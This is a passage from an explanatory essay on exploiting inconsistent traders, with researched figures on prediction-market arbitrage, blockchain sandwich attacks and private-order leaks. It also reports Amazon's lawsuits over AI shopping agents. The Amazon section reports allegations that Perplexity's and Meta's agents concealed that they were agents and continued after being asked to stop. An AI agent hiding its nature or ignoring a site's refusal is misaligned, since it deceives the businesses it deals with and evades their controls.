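On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade Yes shares, which pay $1 if a given event happens, and No shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. If a Yes share costs 46 cents and the matching No share costs 51 cents, an arbitrage agent can buy both for 97 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. This works like the pair of rain tickets, except that two different people can bear the loss. The seller of the Yes share may think the event is unlikely, while the seller of the No share thinks it is likely. Both have consistent opinions and are happy with their price, much like Rabinowicz's married couple.

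Arbitrageurs made an estimated $40 million on Polymarket during the period studied in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, 2025). That figure includes profits from trades within one market and from trades across related markets with inconsistent prices.

A price gap is worth more to an arbitrageur who can profit from it immediately. In some Polymarket contests, exactly one of several outcomes can win, and the platform can convert a No share on one outcome into Yes shares on all the others. Suppose a No share on one of four outcomes costs 60 cents and Yes shares on the other three sell for 22 cents each. An arbitrageur can buy the No share, convert it and sell the Yes shares for a profit of six cents. Without conversion, he might have to buy a complete set of shares and wait for the result. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that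 traders made $1.086 million by methods that used conversion and only $32,000 from complete sets held until the result.

By contrast, *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) searched 3,042 basketball markets and found only seven gaps that someone could have exploited during a game. The search looked only at the best quoted prices and ignored gaps where less than $10 could be traded. The two results don't conflict, because the search counted gaps that were still open, while the $40 million is an estimate of money already taken. A newcomer may find few gaps left in markets where many bots watch the same prices.

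The dean would find a preference cycle less attractive than a price gap he could profit from immediately, because the professor can stop trading before the dean's profit is secure. None of these measurements involves a preference cycle, so they can't show how often arbitrage agents would try to exploit one.

### Hiding the order instead of judging the trader

A trader can keep an order out of the public queue by sending it privately to the firms that assemble blocks, the batches of transactions that a blockchain adds to its ledger. Davide Mancino and Davide Rezzoli found in *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) that 40% of victims switched to private channels within 60 days of an attack.

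Private channels don't identify exploiters. They try to take away the knowledge of the victim's order that a sandwich needs, and they require the user to trust somebody else with it. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, looked for sandwiches of protected orders on six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026:

| Blockchain | Protection | Whom users must trust | Attacks | Attackers' net profit |
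|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | Orders go only to the next few block producers | Those producers | 28.0 million | $345.2 million |
| Tron | Public queue in order of arrival | Producers, to keep to that order | 38,567 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | Private channels | Firms that assemble blocks, and sometimes auction operators and bidders | 30,607 | $254,566 |
| Base | One operator with a private queue | The operator | 1,889 | $2,416 |
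| Arbitrum | One operator with a private queue | The operator | 0 | None |
| Monad | Orders go only to the next few block producers | Those producers | 0 | None |

The counts include only bots that made at least a hundred sandwich attacks, most of them profitable, so they leave out occasional attackers. The counts of zero for Arbitrum and Monad are hard to interpret because Base and Solana protect orders in similar ways but still have attacks. Monad had also been running for less than a year.

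Hiding orders makes attacks harder. On Ethereum, a bot that attacks a private order usually can't place its trades directly around the victim's. The median gap between the bot's purchase and the victim's is 58 transactions, compared with one in the public queue, and other people's trades in that gap can ruin the attack. Even so, 91.9% of these attacks made money before fees, against 98.9% of public ones. During the first busy period, in 2024, Heimbach and colleagues counted about 96 attacks a day on private orders, far fewer than the thousands on public ones. Measuring how much safer a private order is would also require the number of orders sent by each route.

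The counts are uncertain. Mancino and Rezzoli found 2,932 sandwiches of private orders in November and December 2024, which cost the victims $409,237, or about $131 per order. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer, and think some of the earlier study's victims had actually used the public queue while the service that recorded it was down.

### How private orders leak

Some private channels on Ethereum auction the right to trade just after a pending order. They show bots some details of the order, the bots bid, and the user who placed the order gets part of the winning bid. The operator has to reveal enough for the bots to bid but not enough for them to attack the order.

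One of these channels, MEVBlocker, leaves out the sender's tolerance and mixes real orders with decoys. Another, MEV-Share, reveals only a few details and scrambles each order's identifying code. These precautions can fail when users send the same order through both channels, as some do. A bot that watches both can scramble MEVBlocker's codes in the same way and look for matches to tell the real orders from the decoys. Of the victims that Heimbach and colleagues could link to an auction, 28.3% had appeared in both channels. Matching is therefore a plausible cause, though nobody observed the bot doing it.

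A third channel, Blink, screens counterparties by approving each bidder before showing them the full order. Blink had carried the orders of 62.2% of the victims linked to an auction, and for about a third of them it was the only channel in the data. The orders could have leaked elsewhere, but if an approved bidder was responsible, Blink's screening let through a bidder it should have kept out, just as the professor's would let through a dean with good references.

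All 30,607 attacks on private Ethereum orders came from seven bots. Most of the bots ran in turn, with one stopping in the same week the next began. Heimbach and colleagues conclude from the bots' code and setup that one entity ran all seven. A blacklist of addresses would have treated these Sybil identities as seven separate attackers. The 8,631 bots active on Solana may have many more owners.

Ethereum also occasionally discards a block after broadcasting it, which exposes any private orders inside. Some of these orders then appear in the public queue, where many bots compete to attack them, while others are visible only to bots that examine discarded blocks. The median attack on the less visible orders netted $37, with fees taking 11% of the gross profit. On orders that had reached the public queue, it netted one cent because fees took 76%.

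Competition among the bots exploiting a victim doesn't protect the victim in the way that competition among deans protects the professor. The deans compete by offering her lower prices, whereas the bots bid against each other for a place in the block, so the profit they give up goes on fees.

### A race, and some predictable customers

Tron keeps its queue public and tries to stop attacks by processing orders in the sequence they arrive. A bot can still get ahead if it sees an order soon after the sender submits it and has a faster connection to the block producer. Tron claims that its rule blocks about 98% of front-running. Heimbach and colleagues reject this claim because the bots they found made money on 74% to 96% of their sandwiches. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their data include a sandwich only if the bot got ahead of the victim, and so leave out every race that a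 bot lost. The 38,567 attacks do show that the rule can fail often enough for bots to profit from it.

On Base, one bot seems to have attacked orders without seeing them. Three addresses made more than 230 purchases, spending similar amounts on a different token about every two minutes. The bot learned the pattern, bought the next token a block or two ahead of them and sold it afterwards. Guessing worked poorly compared with seeing the orders, since only 51% of the bot's attacks made money and they grossed $206 in all. But no private channel could have prevented these losses. A shopping agent that reorders the same goods every Monday would be just as easy to predict.

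### Removing the untrustworthy intermediaries

Solana's attempts to deal with sandwich attacks included screening the intermediaries, who produce the blocks, instead of the traders. Until March 2024, the company Jito ran a service that let bots watch a stream of pending orders. At that time, half of all attacks took place in blocks from producers with more than one and a half times their expected share. Jito closed the stream, and then the Solana Foundation and two large funds that supply producers with the tokens they need withdrew their support, one after another, from producers they held responsible.

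In the final period, which began in October 2025, only 2% of attacks fell in the blocks of producers with such an excess. But bots were still making about 20,000 attacks a day, compared with 28,000 in the months after the stream closed and 46,000 in the period after that. They now spread nearly every attack over several blocks. Trading volume also changes, so these totals don't measure how many attacks the removals prevented, but they do show that the bots had another way of reaching orders.

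That other way may involve trading apps. Users of one app, Axiom, made up more than 37% of victims from the spring of 2025 onwards, at least thirteen times their share of trades. Counting only attacks with a single victim cuts the excess by about half. Axiom marks nearly all of its orders with a flag against front-running, but the flag is binding on only one of the routes an order can take to a block producer. Heimbach and colleagues can't tell whether orders leak from the apps or app users trade more in small pools, where attacks are more profitable.

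### One price for everyone in the batch

A batch auction collects the orders that arrive within some interval and executes them at a single price. A bot that buys in the same batch as its victim pays the same price, so it has no cheaper tokens to sell. To sandwich her trade, it would have to buy in one batch and sell in a later one, and other traders might move the price against it in between.

Traders in a batch don't need to know who else is in it, but they do have to trust whoever collects the orders and works out the price, since that person could leak an order, leave it out or favour a friend. Separating a bot's two trades in time makes a sandwich attack riskier for the bot but still possible, as shown by the attacks that stretch over several Solana blocks.

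Encryption could hide an order from the intermediaries too, by keeping its contents secret until its place in the block is final. An app could still leak the order before encrypting it, and a regular customer would still be predictable.

### Amazon refuses the agents

In online shopping, the seller often does the screening, and the traders it turns away now include AI agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for users. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026), Amazon accused the company of not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person, and of refusing to stop when asked.

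In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, from Amazon's store. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding of strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Her order treated Amazon's consent as necessary even when the customer had agreed.

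The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold that month and overturned it on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the reasoning. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help. It limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in that law and left open whether Amazon could win on other grounds.

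Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider its decision, but the judges left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the judges. In the most recent ruling, which Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, a federal judge narrowed the amended lawsuit but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads. The ruling doesn't settle whether those claims are true.

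None of these rulings requires Amazon to serve an agent. On 20 September, it began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

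Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, in The Indian Express, quotes Perplexity's less flattering explanation that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on the site. Security and advertising could both be real motives. But an agent that ignores advertisements and compares prices defends the shopper against the seller, and a seller that is allowed to refuse agents can remove this defence by making shoppers deal with it themselves.

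### What an agent's credentials can prove

One response to Amazon's complaint about disclosure would be to give each agent an identifier that names the company behind it, the person it acts for, or both. The agent could sign every request with a secret key, and the seller could check the signature against a public register. A payment credential can also record what the user has authorised, such as one purchase of up to $50. Visa and Mastercard have introduced credentials for shopping agents.

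Such a credential gives the seller good evidence that it isn't dealing with an impostor or a stolen card. It is less useful to the agent, because an exploiter who keeps his promises, as the dean does, would pass any such check. A credential would protect the professor only if it came with a record of how the dean's past customers fared over whole series of trades.

An honest identifier also makes an agent easier to block. If Muse identified itself on every page, Amazon could block it without having to detect it first. Developers therefore have a reason not to identify their agents unless sellers commit to serving the ones that are identified.

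Proof of personhood addresses the problem that new identities are easy to create. It shows that a credential belongs to a real person who holds only one, without revealing who that person is. The gatherings that Ford and Strauss proposed are an early version. One person can run a thousand software agents, so the scheme works only if all of them have to show that they share an owner. An exploiter with 42 names would then count as one trader.

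An honest user is also at risk if her agent shows the same identifier everywhere, because sellers can combine their records of what she buys and search them for a preference cycle. Using a different pseudonym in each market would prevent this, but it would also stop the markets from warning one another about an exploiter.

### Whether AI arbitrageurs make screening impractical

Software removes some of the obstacles that protected people from money pumps. An exploiter making ten test offers a second could try all 4,950 pairs among a hundred options in about eight minutes. At one offer a week, this would take 95 years. But a victim can still hold the exploiter to the slower pace by limiting how many offers it considers.

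Speed also raises the share of bad offers. Suppose only one trader in 10,000 is an exploiter, but his software makes a thousand opening offers for each one an honest trader makes. Exploiters then make about 9% of opening offers, which is above the professor's limit of 7.7% when she gains $5 from an honest trader and loses $60 to an exploiter.

A good screen would let her keep trading. The table gives the share of exploiters the screen must catch to make trading worthwhile for her, if it wrongly turns away one honest trader in fifty. The last column assumes that something else, such as competition, has already cut her loss to $6.

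| Share of offers from exploiters | Must catch, if each costs her $60 | Must catch, if each costs her $6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 27% | None |
| 30% | 81% | None |
| 50% | 92% | 18% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 91% |

AI could help her reach the higher figures. A program can compare every offer with everything she has ever held, at almost no cost, and boredom and flattery don't affect it. It could also draw on the experience of thousands of other users. But an exploiter can use the same tools to try to find out what the screen lets through. If the screen misses 8% of exploiters, independently each time, one who keeps returning under new names has a better than even chance of getting past it within nine attempts. Even a screen this good is therefore of limited use where new names are easy to get, and AI detection and verified identity work much better together.

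The blockchain evidence supports part of the pessimistic case. Names are free there, bots respond within seconds, and attacks continued after several rounds of removals. But most of these bots profit from orders they can read, not from any deep understanding of the people who sent them. Experiments in laboratory marketplaces haven't yet established how well AI agents can learn a stranger's preferences from conversation and test offers, or notice when someone is learning theirs.

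Reducing the loss helps her more than improving the screen. When half of all offers come from exploiters, a screen that catches one in five is good enough if the loss is $6 but far too weak if it is $60. Batch auctions, hidden limits and competing dealers all reduce the loss, and none requires her to know anything about the trader.

Even at fair prices, though, the professor would keep repeating her cycle of trades, and her own software could cost her more than the dean did. If she gave a trading agent her preferences and it completed the cycle every second at $6 a time, it would cost her $21,600 an hour. The agent would therefore need a spending limit even in a market with no exploiters.
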